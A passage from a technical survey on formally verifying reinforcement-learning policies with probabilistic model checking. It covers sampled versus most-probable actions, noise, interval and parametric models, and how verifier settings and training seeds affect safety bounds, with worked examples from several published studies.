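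COOL-MC followed only the most probable action when a policy output action probabilities. Gross and Spieker extended the method in 2024 to follow every action with a probability above zero. The extended method weights each transition by the probability of the action that causes it, and adds the results when several actions lead to the same state.

In full, their small example has an agent in state A that moves up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7. Moving up leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.8. Moving down leads to C with probability 0.4 and to D with probability 0.6. The chain's transitions are therefore:

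- A to B: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06
- A to C: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52
- A to D: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

A tool that follows only the most probable action, down, never adds B to the chain. If B were a collision, the tool would calculate a collision probability of 0 for this step instead of 0.06.

### Stating the property in PCTL

Storm also needs the property in a formal language. These studies use probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which describes sequences of states and limits their probability. The user first labels the states, for example with "coll" for a collision. A few expressions are enough for the properties here:

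- ◇ coll means that the agent eventually collides.
- ◇≤100 coll means that it collides within 100 steps.
- a U b, read "a until b", means that a holds in every state until the agent reaches one where b holds.
- P≤0.01(◇ coll) means that the probability of an eventual collision is at most 0.01. Storm can return a yes-or-no verdict on this or calculate the probability itself.

"Until" can express conditions on how an agent reaches its goal. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, used it on a model of intensive care built from about 17,000 patient records. One property is that a patient survives without entering a state of severe organ dysfunction. The highest probability any treatment policy can achieve is 0.47 for this property and 0.875 for survival by any route.

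For a property without a time limit, the model checker can't simply count down the remaining steps. It solves a system of equations instead. Let x_s be the probability of an eventual collision from state s. This is 1 if s is a collision and 0 if no collision is reachable from s. For every other state, with P_π as the chain's transition probabilities,

x_s = Σ_s′ P_π(s, s′) · x_s′

Storm can also analyse the full MDP, where the choice of action is still open, and find the highest and lowest probability that any policy could achieve. These limits hold for every training run and for both ways of choosing actions. In the sepsis model, the probability of survival is between 0.633 and 0.875 under any policy. But the limits are often too wide to be useful. In all four of Gross and Spieker's checks, the upper limit was 1.

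### One network, two answers

Gross and Spieker trained a PPO policy for each of three simplified games. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road. In Crazy Climber, a climber must dodge falling objects. In Avoidance, an agent on a grid must keep clear of two moving obstacles. Each cell below gives the probability of the property, the number of states in the chain and the total time.

| Game and property | Most probable action | Sampled actions |
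|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaches the other side | 0.7 / 123 / 2.5 s | 0.7 / 496 / 11 s |
| Freeway: returns to the start after entering the road | 1.0 / 21 / 0.5 s | 1.0 / 272 / 6 s |
| Crazy Climber: eventually collides | 0.0 / 8,192 / 146 s | 1.0 / 40,960 / 1,313 s |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 / 625 / 1.5 s | 0.84 / 15,625 / 1,325 s |

The Crazy Climber network never collides if it always takes its most probable action, but it is certain to collide if it samples its actions. The result of 0.0 for the most probable actions means that none of the 8,192 states they can lead to is a collision. With sampling, the climber can reach five times as many states, including some outside this safe set.

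The matching results in the other games are weaker evidence that the choice doesn't matter. The Freeway probabilities have only one decimal place, so they could differ by almost 0.1. In Avoidance, the two versions seem to behave very differently. There are 25³ = 15,625 ways to place an agent and two obstacles on a 5 × 5 grid, and 25² = 625 ways to place the obstacles alone. The most probable actions therefore appear to keep the agent in one cell while the obstacles move around it. Standing still and moving about happen to carry the same risk over 100 steps, but may not over 10 steps or with different obstacles.

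Checking the sampled version took 4 to 12 times as long in Freeway, 9 times in Crazy Climber and almost 900 times in Avoidance. Nearly all of this time went into building the chain. Storm handled the full models, which don't involve the network, in two seconds or less.

The full models also have the same number of states as the chains for sampled actions, so leaving out unreachable states did not reduce the number of states here. This is expected with softmax, because an agent that might take any action can reach every state that any policy could reach. The chains had fewer transitions, but still more than half as many as the full models. The large savings that COOL-MC achieved with one action per state may therefore disappear when the agent samples.

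### How small risks add up

Gross and Spieker don't explain why the Crazy Climber result reverses. The following calculation shows how such a reversal can happen, but it is not from their paper.

Suppose that an agent's most probable action is always safe, but that at each step it has a small probability e of drawing an action that causes a collision. It survives T steps with probability (1 − e)^T, so

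Pr[collision within T steps] = 1 − (1 − e)^T

If e is one in a thousand, the collision probability is about 10% over 100 steps, 63% over 1,000 and more than 99.99% over 10,000. For any e above 0, it approaches 100% as the number of steps grows. The version that always takes the most probable action has e = 0, so its collision probability stays at 0. To keep the risk over 1,000 steps below 1%, e must be no more than about one in 100,000.

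In a finite Markov chain, an agent eventually collides with probability 1 if a collision remains possible from every state it can reach, even if the risk varies from step to step. For some number of steps n and some probability c above zero, the agent has at least probability c of colliding within the next n steps from any state it can reach. The probability that it survives k such periods is therefore at most (1 − c)^k, which tends to 0 as k grows.

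A time limit or a safe ending prevents the risk from reaching certainty. Avoidance has a time limit, and Freeway has a safe ending because the episode ends once the chicken has crossed the road. The Crazy Climber property has no time limit, and a collision probability of exactly 1 would mean that the climber has no safe ending either when it samples its actions.

Whether an event is certain in a finite Markov chain depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. If the 1.0 for Crazy Climber is exact and the policy gives every action a nonzero probability, then every other policy that does so will also collide with probability 1, whatever seed it was trained with. Comparing training runs by this probability would therefore not distinguish a policy that makes a fatal mistake every ten steps from one that makes it every ten million.

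A property with a time limit would distinguish these two policies, and so would the expected number of steps before a collision. In 2022, Gross and colleagues calculated this number for their obstacle task as 471 steps on the 10 × 10 grid and 546 on the 11 × 11 grid. These figures are more informative than a statement that the agent will eventually collide.

Marzari and colleagues list the accumulation of rare risks over long episodes as an open problem. They note that worst-case methods either miss this accumulated risk or greatly overestimate it. Exact calculation avoids both errors but works only for models small enough to build.

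### What the exact result depends on

The method needs discrete states and actions, so verifying a Turtlebot agent would require either rounding the continuous lidar readings first or using a method that calculates bounds instead of an exact probability. For policies with memory, Gross suggests adding the relevant history to the state, which makes the model larger.

The model's probabilities must be known, and the result is exact only for that model. The sepsis model's probabilities are estimated from patients treated between 2001 and 2012, and its 716 clinical states are clusters of similar patients. Errors in these estimates affect the calculated survival probability, even when it is given to four decimal places.

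In *RAVE*, Guo, Lee and colleagues add two approximations to existing verifiers so that these can handle policies that sample their actions in environments with unknown transition probabilities. They report a proof that the technique guarantees safety while the agent is running, and tests on three tasks in which the agent still performed well. This is useful because the transition probabilities of real environments are rarely all known. But the guarantee depends on how well the approximations represent the real policy and environment, so it isn't interchangeable with an exact probability for a given model.

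Gross and Spieker trained one policy per game, always with seed 128, so these results don't show what would change with retraining. The Crazy Climber result proves that a reversal can happen, but not how often. Another training run might produce a network that also collides when it takes its most probable action.

The exact method does remove sampling error, as their Freeway policy illustrates. The chicken earns a reward of 1 for crossing and the episode then ends, so the average reward per episode is also the success rate. This average was 0.78 over 100 training episodes, while the calculated probability of success for the trained policy was 0.7. With 100 episodes, the standard error is about 0.05, so chance could explain the difference, as could changes to the policy during those episodes.

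### Later tools mostly check one action per state

The method for sampled actions dates from 2024, but later work with COOL-MC has mostly gone back to deterministic policies. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) defines a policy as a function that gives one action for each state. *COOL-MC* (2026), which applies the tool to maintaining a network of bridges, uses the same definition.

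The sepsis study does the same, although its policy comes from PPO. Its survival probability of 0.875 is the maximum for any policy, so if a hospital system sampled actions from the same network's probabilities, patients' chance of survival in the model could be lower but not higher. The study doesn't calculate how much lower.

In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) applied the approach to language models, which generate text piece by piece. Their tool prompts the language model for an action by describing each state in words, then converts the reply into an action. Language models usually draw each piece of text at random, so the same prompt can produce different actions. The tool fixes the random seed so that the same prompt always produces the same reply.

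Fixing the random seed gives the agent one randomly chosen action for each state, which may not be the most probable one, and keeps that action for the whole check. Another seed could give different actions, and therefore a different Markov chain, without any retraining. The verdict therefore applies to the model with the seed used in the check, not to the model as people normally use it.

One task in the study is Frozen Lake, in which an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. The agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. Four of the five language models fell in with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth never fell in, but its chain had only four states, too few for a path to the goal. The study doesn't show how much these differences would change with another seed.

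To check sampled actions exactly, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb would need the probability of each possible answer, but Ollama, the software they used to run the language models, did not provide next-token probabilities.

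## Noise in the environment

A policy that passed its safety check may become unsafe if its environment changes, even though its weights stay the same. Sensor noise changes the readings that the policy receives, while faulty motors and slipping wheels change what happens after it chooses an action. A model can include both kinds of error if their probabilities are known. Often they aren't, which leaves the model's transition probabilities uncertain. Reducing this uncertainty requires data from the real environment, not more simulated episodes of the same model.

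### How sensor noise changes a policy's actions

With noisy sensors, even a deterministic policy can act as if it drew its actions at random. Suppose a robot turns when its front sensor reads less than 20 cm and drives forward otherwise. An obstacle is 18 cm away, and the sensor's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 cm. About 16% of the readings are then above 20 cm, so the robot drives forward with probability 0.16. In general, if Pr(o|s) is the probability of reading o in state s, the action probabilities become

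π̃(a|s) = Σ_o Pr(o|s) · π(a|o)

and a model checker can use them in the same way as those of an agent that samples its actions.

This formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent. A badly mounted sensor that always reads 3 cm too far would make the robot drive at this obstacle every time.

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) shows that the optimal policies for safety-constrained tasks are vulnerable to an adversary that distorts their observations, even if they meet their constraints in a noise-free simulation. A plausible reason is that a policy usually earns the most reward by using its whole safety allowance, which leaves no margin for error. But the result doesn't give a collision probability under ordinary noise, which rarely produces the most harmful error at every step.

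*CORE-RL* (2026) tests policies under random sensor and action noise, each at three strengths (0, 0.05 and 0.10), which gives nine combinations. Every trained policy runs for 10,000 episodes per combination and gets a separate verdict for each, with a permitted failure probability of 0.05. Because nine tests give nine chances of a false pass, the study makes each test stricter. Since the weights stay fixed, differences between one policy's nine verdicts come from noise or sampling error, not from retraining.

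### A Markov chain of risk levels

Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021), in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, examined how sensor noise affects several safety-related properties of one policy. They trained a Turtlebot3 Waffle Pi robot in a simulated maze to reach a goal without hitting anything, using Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions. The policy is deterministic and converts lidar readings into a forward speed and a turning speed.

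No formal model of the robot's surroundings was available, so the verification used a much smaller Markov chain built from recorded episodes, or trajectories. The chain tracks only the distance to the nearest obstacle and has five states: more than 3 metres, where the risk is negligible; 2 to 3 metres; 1 to 2 metres; less than 1 metre; and a crash.

For each pair of levels i and j, they counted the number of moves n_ij from i to j and estimated the transition probability as

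p̂_ij = n_ij / Σ_k n_ik

If the robot makes 100 recorded moves from the closest level and 5 of them end in a crash, the estimated crash probability from that level is 0.05.

A second chain determines when the mission ends. At each step it ends with probability 1/L, where L is the average mission length in the test data. Dong and colleagues combined the two chains in the model checker PRISM and defined safety as

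Safety = P=?[◇(terminated ∧ ¬crash)]

This is the probability that the mission eventually ends without a crash. With "=?", PRISM calculates this probability instead of comparing it with a threshold.

The small chain makes the calculation easy but introduces errors that more data won't remove. A robot 1.5 metres from a wall may be driving towards it or away from it, and the chain gives both cases the same crash risk. The random mission length also affects the result. If every mission lasted exactly 100 steps and each step had a 1% crash risk, 37% of missions would end safely. With a chain that ends each mission with probability 1/100 per step, the figure is 50%.

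### Why two scores improved as noise increased

Dong and colleagues then increased the noise level σ from 0.1 to 2.0 for one well-trained policy. They drew the noise from a half-Gaussian distribution, which is one side of the bell curve, so the errors all have the same sign and average about 0.8σ. If σ is in metres, like the lidar readings, the average error at the highest level is 1.6 metres, about half the sensor's 3.15-metre range.

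| Score | What the formula measures | Effect of more noise |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Probability that the mission ends without a crash | Fell |
| Robustness | The same probability, given that the robot reaches the closest risk level | Fell |
| Detection | 1 − (steps before the robot first reaches the closest level) / (length of a safe mission) | Rose |
| Resilience | 1 − (total deviation from negligible risk in a safe mission) / (largest possible deviation) | Rose |

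Safety and robustness fell roughly in line with the share of successful missions. The rise in the other two scores doesn't mean noise made the robot better at anything.

The detection score is meant to measure how quickly the robot notices a disturbance, but the formula only counts the steps before the robot gets dangerously close to an obstacle. If safe missions last 40 steps and the robot gets that close after 30, the score is 0.25. If noise causes the robot to get that close after 10 steps, the score rises to 0.75.

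The resilience score can rise with noise because it leaves out missions that end in a crash. Suppose missions last 20 steps and the largest deviation per step is 3, so the largest possible total is 60. With little noise, 90 missions have a total deviation of 10 and 10 have a total of 40. The average is 13, and the score is 1 − 13/60 = 0.78. With more noise, the 10 riskier missions crash and drop out of the average, which raises the score to 1 − 10/60 = 0.83. Dong and colleagues also suggest this explanation, and add that many of the additional risky situations may have been easy to recover from.

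The proposed method determines the risk levels from the sensor readings. If it used the noisy readings, some of the change in the scores could come from assigning steps to the wrong level.

### What 300 episodes and 300 trajectories show

Dong and colleagues also followed the scores over the first 300 training episodes. They all fluctuated strongly at first, while the policy was changing quickly. During this phase, the robot explored cautiously and never reached its goal, but its safety score was high. The safety formula counts any episode that ends without a crash, including those that end because the robot is stuck for more than 1,000 steps.

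After the robot first reached its goal, the much larger reward began to reshape the policy. Exploration still caused crashes, although safety and robustness stayed high. By the end, all the scores had settled apart from small oscillations. Training stabilized resilience and detection but didn't improve them, and Dong and colleagues attribute this to training not being aimed at improving either one. Their curve shows how the scores changed during training, but it doesn't show whether another run would settle at the same values.

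In a separate experiment, Dong and colleagues tested how many trajectories the Markov chain needs by increasing the number to 500. They found that the results were stable, especially from about 300, and then used 300 for all their other analyses.

This stability concerns one given policy, not the policies that other seeds would produce.

The curve can look flat even if the estimated crash rate is still two or three percentage points off, because after 300 missions, one more can change a simple crash rate by at most a third of a percentage point. Dong and colleagues cite a method for calculating confidence intervals but did not use it. In the example with 5 crashes in 100 moves, a 95% confidence interval for the crash probability would run from about 0.016 to 0.113.

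They also chose the noise distribution themselves. Engineers have to learn a real sensor's noise distribution from data, which adds another source of error. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) describes a way to build a model of perception errors that, with high probability, does not understate the danger. Combining it with a similarly cautious model of the controller and vehicle gives a cautious model of the whole system. The study tests this on emergency braking for cars.

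### Actions that fail or repeat

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) studies faults that occur after the policy has chosen an action. Its method, MOSAIC, replaces each action with the sequences of actions that might occur, each with its probability. If a motor ignores a command with probability p, the result is an empty sequence with probability p and the intended action with probability 1 − p. A "sticky" action happens twice with probability p and once otherwise. The policy and the physics are deterministic, so these faults are the only source of randomness.

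The failure probability from a single starting state is easy to calculate. With sticky actions, each step has two possible outcomes, so seven steps produce at most 2⁷ = 128 histories. But there are infinitely many starting states, so MOSAIC groups them into regions and calculates an upper bound on the failure probability for each region.

In a simplified example that is not from the paper, a robot drives 10 cm towards a wall if it is more than 15 cm away, and otherwise stops. Without faults, it never hits the wall. But with probability 0.2, the action sticks and the robot drives 20 cm instead of 10.

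Suppose the robot starts between 15 and 30 cm from the wall, and the verifier treats this range as one region. A double move, which has probability 0.2, takes the region to between −5 and 10 cm. Part of this range is behind the wall, so the verifier counts the whole outcome as a crash. A normal move takes the region to between 5 and 20 cm. In the part above 15 cm, the robot drives again and has another 0.2 chance of a double move that ends in a crash. The upper bound on the crash probability is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36.

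No starting position actually has both risks. Splitting the region gives better bounds:

- From 15 to 20 cm, only a double move on the first step causes a crash, so the probability is 0.2.
- From 20 to 25 cm, the robot stops safely after either kind of move, so the probability is 0.
- From 25 to 30 cm, a crash requires a normal move and then a double move, so the probability is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

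MOSAIC does the same with real policies. It bounds the network's outputs to divide each region into pieces where the network always chooses the same action. Then it calculates where each piece could end up after every possible fault. In the resulting MDP, the open choice is between the pieces of a region, not between the robot's actions. A model checker finds the highest failure probability over these choices. Bacci and Parker prove that this probability is never below the true failure probability of any state in the region. If a bound is too high to be useful, MOSAIC splits the region and recalculates.

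The tests covered policies for two tasks, a pendulum that must stay upright and CartPole. Both policies had three layers of 64 neurons, and every action had a 0.2 probability of sticking. The pendulum model grew to about 160,000 states over seven steps, and to about 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting. The CartPole model needed up to about 75,000 states. The calculations took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 minutes for CartPole.

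For the pendulum, some starting regions had an upper bound of zero, so no combination of sticky actions could cause a failure within seven steps. Splitting revealed more such regions. Large parts of CartPole's starting region also had bounds close to zero.

The result covers only seven steps and may not hold for longer periods, just as the CartPole policies passed for 10 steps but not for 200. Bacci and Parker trained the policies in this experiment in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The faults were present during training, so the experiment doesn't show how a policy trained in a fault-free simulator would perform when faults occur.

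Upper bounds are a poor basis for comparing training runs. If one run's policy has a bound of 0.05 and another's has a bound of 0.3, the second policy may still be safer, because its bound may be further above the true value. Bacci and Parker mention lower bounds as future work. Adding these would show which policy is safer if the two policies' ranges didn't overlap.

### When the probabilities themselves are uncertain

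Bacci and Parker assume that the probability of a fault is known. If it isn't, the model can include it as an unknown parameter.

The policies θ₁ and θ₂ from the earlier example, which move forward at an obstacle with probabilities 0.01 and 0.3, illustrate this. If moving forward hits the obstacle with an unknown probability h instead of 0.2, the collision probability of θ₂ over three steps becomes a function:

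q(h) = 1 − (1 − 0.3h)³

This is a parametric model. With h = 0.2, the function gives the earlier value of 0.169. If tests show only that h is between 0.1 and 0.3, the collision probability is between 0.087 and 0.246 for θ₂ and between 0.003 and 0.009 for θ₁.

With a threshold of 0.01, θ₁ passes and θ₂ fails for every h in the range. With a threshold of 0.2, θ₂ passes only if h is at most 0.239, so deciding whether it passes requires a more precise measurement of h.

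The slope of the function shows how sensitive the result is to h. At h = 0.2, raising h by 0.01 increases the collision probability by about 0.008 for θ₂ but only 0.0003 for θ₁. So retraining can change a policy's sensitivity to the environment as well as its collision probability. Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, calculate such slopes for models with over a million states and thousands of parameters. Their method can also find the parameters with the steepest slopes, which are most worth measuring precisely.

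An interval MDP is a related model that gives every transition probability its own lower and upper limit. Verifying a fixed policy then means finding its worst result over all probabilities within these limits. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, compares this to a game in which one player chooses the policy and then an adversary, often called "Nature", chooses the transition probabilities.

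The limits usually come from the same kind of counts that Dong and colleagues used, but with a confidence interval around each estimate. If a state and action never occur together in the data, every transition from that pair gets the interval from 0 to 1.

Separate intervals can make the result far too cautious if several transitions depend on the same unknown quantity. Suppose a robot's wheels pull it to the left with probability x at each step, and otherwise to the right. It passes an obstacle on its left and then one on its right, and hits an obstacle only if the wheels pull it toward that obstacle, so it passes both safely with probability (1 − x) · x. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, this probability is between 0.24 and 0.25. An interval model ignores that both steps share the same x, so it allows probabilities from 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

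In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) simulated 100,000 episodes of each task and calculated ranges for one fixed policy with 99.9% confidence. In an aircraft task, using a separate interval for each transition probability put the policy's probability of success between 0.67 and 0.814. Accounting for the parameters that transitions share narrowed the range to between 0.725 and 0.761.

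The difference was much greater for a Mars rover that communicates through unreliable satellite links. Its model has about a million transitions but only six unknown parameters. From the same data, separate intervals gave a success probability between 0 and 0.797, while shared parameters gave one between 0.488 and 0.515. The narrower range is valid only if the formulas that connect the parameters to the transitions are correct. The method partly checks these formulas, which are probably wrong if no parameter values fit all the intervals.

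### Testing a learned policy in many environments

The worst case can be a poor guide if it hardly ever occurs. For example, a drone policy that is safe in a hurricane might be too cautious on every other day. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) therefore treats the environment as a random draw. For a drone, each draw is a day with its own wind conditions, and the policy's probability of success differs from day to day.

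Most of the experiments used 600 sampled environments, 300 to learn a policy and the other 300 to verify it. Some of the policies came from robust meta-reinforcement learning, which trains one policy to perform well even in the worst of many environments. For each verification environment, an interval MDP built from up to a million recorded episodes gave a lower bound on the policy's success probability.

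According to these limits, the best drone policy had a success probability of at least 0.71 in all 300 environments. With 99% confidence, the chance that its success probability would fall below 0.71 in a new environment was at most 2.7%. In a test on 1,000 new environments, it fell below 0.71 in 0.3% of them. Across all six tasks, the corresponding share was between 0.2% and 0.5%, well below the guaranteed maximums.

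The drone has a 2.7% chance of encountering an environment where its policy does worse than guaranteed. Even where the guarantee holds, up to 29% of flights may fail to reach the target safely. The guarantee covers only environments from the same distribution as the tests, so if the drone had been tested only in summer, it would not apply to winter storms.

The interval models describe only the environments, so an engineer could reuse them to check a policy from another training run. The engineer could then compare the two policies on the same 300 environments, without adding variation from new weather. However, a new policy may often take actions that are rare in the recorded data, where the intervals are wide. And if the engineer checks many policies and keeps the best, the 99% confidence no longer applies to that policy without a correction for the number tried.

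## How the verifier's own settings change the answer

The intervals in an interval MDP can also describe a policy whose action probabilities differ from state to state. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) uses them to verify agents that sample their actions in continuous environments, where a model checker cannot visit each of the infinitely many states. This method gives an upper bound on the failure probability. The gap between the bound and the true value depends partly on settings the verifier's user chooses. When only these settings changed, the bound for a car-following task ranged from 0.031 to 0.62.

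### From groups of states to an upper bound

The method starts by grouping states into polyhedra, which are regions with flat sides. A rectangle sets a minimum and maximum for each variable. An octagon also limits the sums and differences of pairs of variables. More general polyhedra can have sides in any directions the user picks beforehand.

The shape matters because a group can contain states that the agent never reaches. Suppose one car always drives 5 metres behind another, and the front car is between 40 and 50 metres along the road. The rear car is then between 35 and 45 metres. A rectangle stores only these two ranges, so it includes the case where the front car is at 40 metres and the rear car is at 45, which is a crash. An octagon also stores the 5-metre gap, so it excludes that case.

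For each group, the verifier finds the lowest and highest probability of every action using mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), a method for maximizing a linear expression under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. The constraints describe the group and the network, with a variable of 0 or 1 for each ReLU to indicate its mode. The verifier solves two MILP problems per action to find the lowest and highest score that the network assigns to it. Softmax is not linear, so the verifier converts the scores into probabilities afterwards.

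Suppose that over a group of states near an obstacle, the score for "forward" lies between −2 and 0 and the score for "turn" between 1 and 2. "Forward" is most likely when its own score is highest and the score for "turn" is lowest, so its probability is at most e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹) = 0.269. The opposite case gives a lower bound of e⁻² / (e⁻² + e²) = 0.018. If the highest "forward" score and the lowest "turn" score occur in different states, no state in the group reaches 0.269.

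The gap between these limits is 0.251. The user sets a maximum gap, φ, and the verifier splits every group whose gap exceeds it. The verifier keeps this group whole at φ = 0.33 but splits it at φ = 0.1. One of the new groups might contain the states where "forward" scores at most −1 and "turn" scores at least 1.5, which narrows the limits to 0.018 and 0.076.

The verifier then builds an interval MDP by calculating where each action could take each piece, grouping the results and repeating this for the chosen number of steps. As in MOSAIC, each group leaves open which piece the agent is in, but here the action probabilities can also vary within their intervals. An extension of PRISM finds the combination of pieces and action probabilities with the highest failure probability.

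If moving forward always causes a collision and turning keeps the robot in the same group, the three-step bound on the collision probability is 1 − (1 − 0.269)³ = 0.61 for the whole group. For the smaller piece, it is 1 − (1 − 0.076)³ = 0.21 if turning also keeps the robot in that piece. A robot that moves forward with probability 0.05 in each of these states has a true collision probability of 0.14 over three steps.

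### What the theorem guarantees

Bacci and Parker prove that for every state s in a group ŝ, and for any number of steps k,

Pr_s[failure within k steps] ≤ Pr_ŝ^max,max[failure within k steps]

The left side is the true probability for the policy. The right side is the highest probability in the interval MDP, maximized over both the choice of pieces and the probabilities that the intervals allow.

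The proof works by induction on the number of steps. With no steps left, a group counts as a failure if any of its states is a failure, so the bound can't be too low. With more steps left, the agent's real state is in one of the pieces, its real action probabilities are within that piece's intervals, and its real next state is in one of the next groups. The model checker therefore takes the maximum over a set of possibilities that includes the agent's real behaviour.

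If the bound for every starting group is at most p, the policy is safe from every starting state, including untested ones. The guarantee covers k steps in an environment with known, deterministic dynamics and no sensor noise. A bound above p leaves the policy's safety undecided, because the true probability may still be below p.

### Twelve bounds for one task

In the car-following task, adaptive cruise control, the front car drives at a constant 28 metres per second. The agent drives the car behind, accelerating or braking at each step. This car starts 3 to 10 metres behind, at 26 to 32 metres per second, and the agent fails if it passes the front car's position. Bacci and Parker calculated the failure bound over seven steps with three kinds of shape and two values of φ.

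They also ran the verifier with and without a containment check. When the check is on and a new group lies entirely inside an earlier one, the verifier merges the two and continues with the larger. This saves work but brings back states that the agent could not reach at that point. Each cell below gives the upper bound and the running time in minutes.

| Shape | φ = 0.33, no merging | φ = 0.5, no merging | φ = 0.33, merging | φ = 0.5, merging |
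|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.040 / 176 | 0.17 / 64 | 0.084 / 85 | 0.62 / 29 |
| Octagons | 0.031 / 152 | 0.12 / 52 | 0.078 / 60 | 0.12 / 30 |
| Custom polyhedra | 0.038 / 113 | 0.16 / 48 | 0.47 / 70 | 0.53 / 34 |

The twelve results don't contradict each other. "At most 0.62" and "at most 0.031" are both true if the real probability is, say, 0.02. The lowest bound is the most informative. With a safety threshold of 0.1, the verifier proves the policy safe under five of the twelve settings and leaves it undecided under the other seven.

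Nearly all of the 0.62 must be overestimation, since 0.031 is also a valid bound. The cars' speeds and starting distance also suggest a large overestimate. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) describes this task with steps of a tenth of a second. If the steps are the same length here, seven of them last 0.7 seconds. Even from the worst starting state, 3 metres behind and 4 metres per second faster, the rear car would close only 2.8 metres in that time at constant speed. To crash within the seven steps, it would have to accelerate at nearly every one.

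More computing time usually lowered the bound, but not always. Custom polyhedra with merging and φ = 0.33 took 70 minutes and gave a bound of 0.47, while octagons without merging and a looser φ = 0.5 took 52 minutes and gave 0.12. Bacci and Parker chose the custom shapes to follow the boundaries between the policy's actions, which keeps the number of groups small. They suspect the resulting groups were so large that they overlapped with the unsafe region.

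Shape made an even greater difference in a second task, where the agent uses a paddle to keep a ball bouncing. With a large starting region, merging and φ = 0.1, rectangles gave a bound of 0.63 over 20 steps and octagons gave 0.0. The two calculations took 30 and 33 minutes. Without merging, rectangles gave 0.006 but took 91 minutes.

Bacci attributes the high value to some rectangles growing so large that they contained most of the other states the agent visited. When one of these rectangles touched the unsafe region, the risk spread back to every group that had merged into it. The verifier did not split them because φ limits only the differences in action probabilities. φ therefore allows a large group in which the policy acts almost the same everywhere, even if one corner is a failure and the rest is harmless.

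### Comparing training runs by their bounds

These experiments vary the verifier's settings, so they don't show how the bounds would differ between training runs. But they show how large the overestimation can be. So, as with MOSAIC, the run with the lower bound may not have the safer policy when two runs are compared.

Using the same settings for both runs prevents some errors, but the overestimation can still differ between runs because it also depends on the policy. Retraining changes where the action probabilities vary and which states the agent visits. A ranking that stays the same under several shapes and values of φ is more credible, but two policies may still differ in how easy they are to verify.

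A lower bound on the failure probability would help, but Bacci and Parker warn that the interval MDP doesn't necessarily provide one, even if the calculation uses the lowest probability in each interval. The calculation still uses the worst piece of each group, and the agent's real state may be in another piece, so the result could be higher than the true failure probability.

For tasks this short, a simple method gives a lower bound, although Bacci and Parker don't report using it. From one exact starting state, two possibilities per step, as with sticky actions, give only 128 histories over seven steps, so a computer can add up the probabilities of the histories that end in failure. The highest total among the starting states tried is a lower bound on the worst case for the whole starting region. If this lower bound is 0.05 for run A and the upper bound for run B is 0.031, then A's worst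 case really is worse, apart from rounding errors.

An engineer may also try many settings on one policy and report the lowest bound. Unlike confidence intervals, the bounds need no correction for the number of attempts, because each one is proven. But a comparison between two policies is unfair if the engineer tries twelve settings on one and only one setting on the other.

Bacci's thesis shows that a change of shape can alter the share of training runs that pass. Bacci trained 22 agents on a slightly different version of the cruise control task, using different seeds and two reward functions. These agents always take the highest-scoring action. The verifier had 300 seconds per agent to prove that the agent would never crash, over any number of steps, by finding a set of safe states that the agent never leaves.

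The verifier could not prove any agent safe when it grouped states into rectangles or octagons. It either ran out of time or returned spurious counterexamples, which are crashes that occur in the groups but not in the real system. With a custom shape that tracked the distance between the cars and ignored their absolute positions, it proved 20 of the 22 agents safe. The training runs were the same for all three shapes, so the difference came from the verifier's settings.

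With a reading error of up to 0.05 in distance and speed, only 5 of the 22 agents passed. Bacci concludes that few agents remain safe when their observations are disturbed. That may be right, but the errors also make verification harder, so failing to prove the other 17 agents safe does not show that they are unsafe. On the simpler bouncing-ball task, all 11 agents, each with a different seed, passed with both rectangles and octagons.

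### Random samples and time limits

The verifier itself uses random numbers. Before splitting a group, it draws 1,000 random states from it and computes the network's action probabilities at each. If the probabilities differ by more than φ, it splits the group without solving the slower MILPs. It also uses the samples to choose where to cut. For each permitted direction, it finds the position that best separates states where an action is likely from states where it is unlikely, then chooses the direction that separates them best.

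A poor sample can't make the bound too low, because even when the sampled probabilities differ by less than φ, the verifier calculates the full range by MILP before it accepts the group. The sampling method in the 2020 study by Corsi and colleagues doesn't include this check.

Random samples can still change how loose the bound is. A different sample may lead to different cuts, which produce different groups and a different result for the same policy. The published table gives one bound per setting and doesn't show how much the bound varies over repeated verifications. An engineer could measure this effect by verifying one policy several times with different verifier seeds. A difference between two training runs may come from the verifier unless it is clearly larger than the variation across these repetitions.

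Time limits also affect which results exist. Bacci and Parker allowed three hours per calculation and mostly report the longest period they could check: 20 steps for the ball, 7 for the cars and 6 for a pendulum that the agent must keep upright. For the pendulum, rectangles gave a bound of 0.057 after about 70 minutes. In Bacci's account of the same experiment, the calculation ran out of time at seven steps with rectangles and at six steps with octagons. A faster computer might have produced a result in both cases. Leaving out such cases can distort a comparison, as with the unanswered cycle queries in the Turtlebot study.

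### Proofs that rounding can break

Most of these proofs concern a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round their results. In single precision, a common number format for neural networks, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 because the format can't store 2²⁴ + 1, while the more accurate double precision gives 1. The order of additions can also change a result, and parallel hardware may vary that order between executions.

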